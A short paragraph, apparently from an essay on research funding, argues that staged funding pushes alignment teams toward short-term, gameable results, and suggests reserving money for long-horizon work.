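Under staged funding, an alignment team that must show results within a year will choose work that can produce them in that time, and it may learn to score well on the funder's tests without getting closer to a breakthrough. Research that needs ten years would look like a failure at every review. The funder could reserve part of the money for such research and use stages for projects with early tests that are hard to game. ARC's work is a good candidate for staged funding because its predictions are easy to test.
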